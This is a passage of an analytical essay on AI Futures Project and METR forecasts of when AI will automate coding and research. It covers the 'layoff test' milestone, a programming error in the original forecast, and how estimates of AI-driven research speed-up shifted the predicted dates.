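The disagreement shifts the forecast by more than two years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, but by only eight months if the doublings accelerate, in which case any horizon is reached before 2029. There is a reasonable argument for acceleration, since an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on its horizon. But METR (2026) warns in its January article on misreadings that there is little data on how strong the effect is. In a later model from the same forecasters, changing this one parameter moved the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

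The original forecast also contained a programming error. AI's speed-up of research was supposed to grow gradually on the way to the milestone, but in one example it was 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early.

#### The layoff test

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later adopted a simpler milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

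This is close to a headcount equivalent, because it compares the output of AI alone with that of a real department working without AI. It also doesn't require choosing a task length, but the forecasters still needed one for their model. Lifland described their disagreement in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. Daniel Kokotajlo thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough, while Lifland thought the horizon would have to be 125 years. Part of the difference came from how they counted the time for jobs that many people do in parallel. Substituting Lifland's number moved the predicted date from October 2028 to December 2029.

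A commenter objected that no company faces a choice between losing its engineers and losing its AI. A company that lost either would probably fall behind its rivals and fail, so companies' behavior couldn't settle a dispute about whether AI had reached the milestone. There is also a wide range between the point where laying off the engineers would be a catastrophe and the point where a company has already laid them off because they weren't worth their pay. One of the forecasters accepted these weaknesses but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

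I think the objection is right that the milestone is hard to observe, but wrong that it is meaningless. A company could give the same project to engineers without AI and to agents without engineers, then compare the results. This would be expensive, and a project of a few weeks wouldn't show what happens after a year without AI or without engineers, but it would be better evidence than imagining the choice between them.

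The more serious risk is that readers will mistake the milestone for a forecast of layoffs. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a week without AI, its agents produce 101 without engineers, and together they produce 250. The company has reached the milestone, yet dismissing the engineers would cut its output by about 60%. A forecast that used the milestone to date unemployment would therefore predict it too early.

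#### The latest dates

The project's forecasts have moved a good deal, partly because the milestone has changed:

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median of 2028 (Jurkovic) or 2030 (Lifland) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
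| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone extends the layoff test to research. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

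The largest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the AI Futures Project calculates that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model put the chance of a multiple that high by November below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, these forecasts predicted the speedup too late. The project seems to have made the opposite error earlier, since it attributed the poor score of AI 2027's prediction about uplift partly to an initial overestimate.

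Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match a multiple of 1.7, the median is February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a multiple of 1.2 in May. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several use Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate. Cotra goes further, concluding from the same assessment that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

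This somewhat resembles what happened in March, when one surprising and very uncertain measurement changed a forecast severalfold. If Anthropic's true acceleration is closer to the 1.4 that METR calculated with all developers' models, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is multiplying the pace by only about 1.3. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt expected and would justify a much smaller revision.
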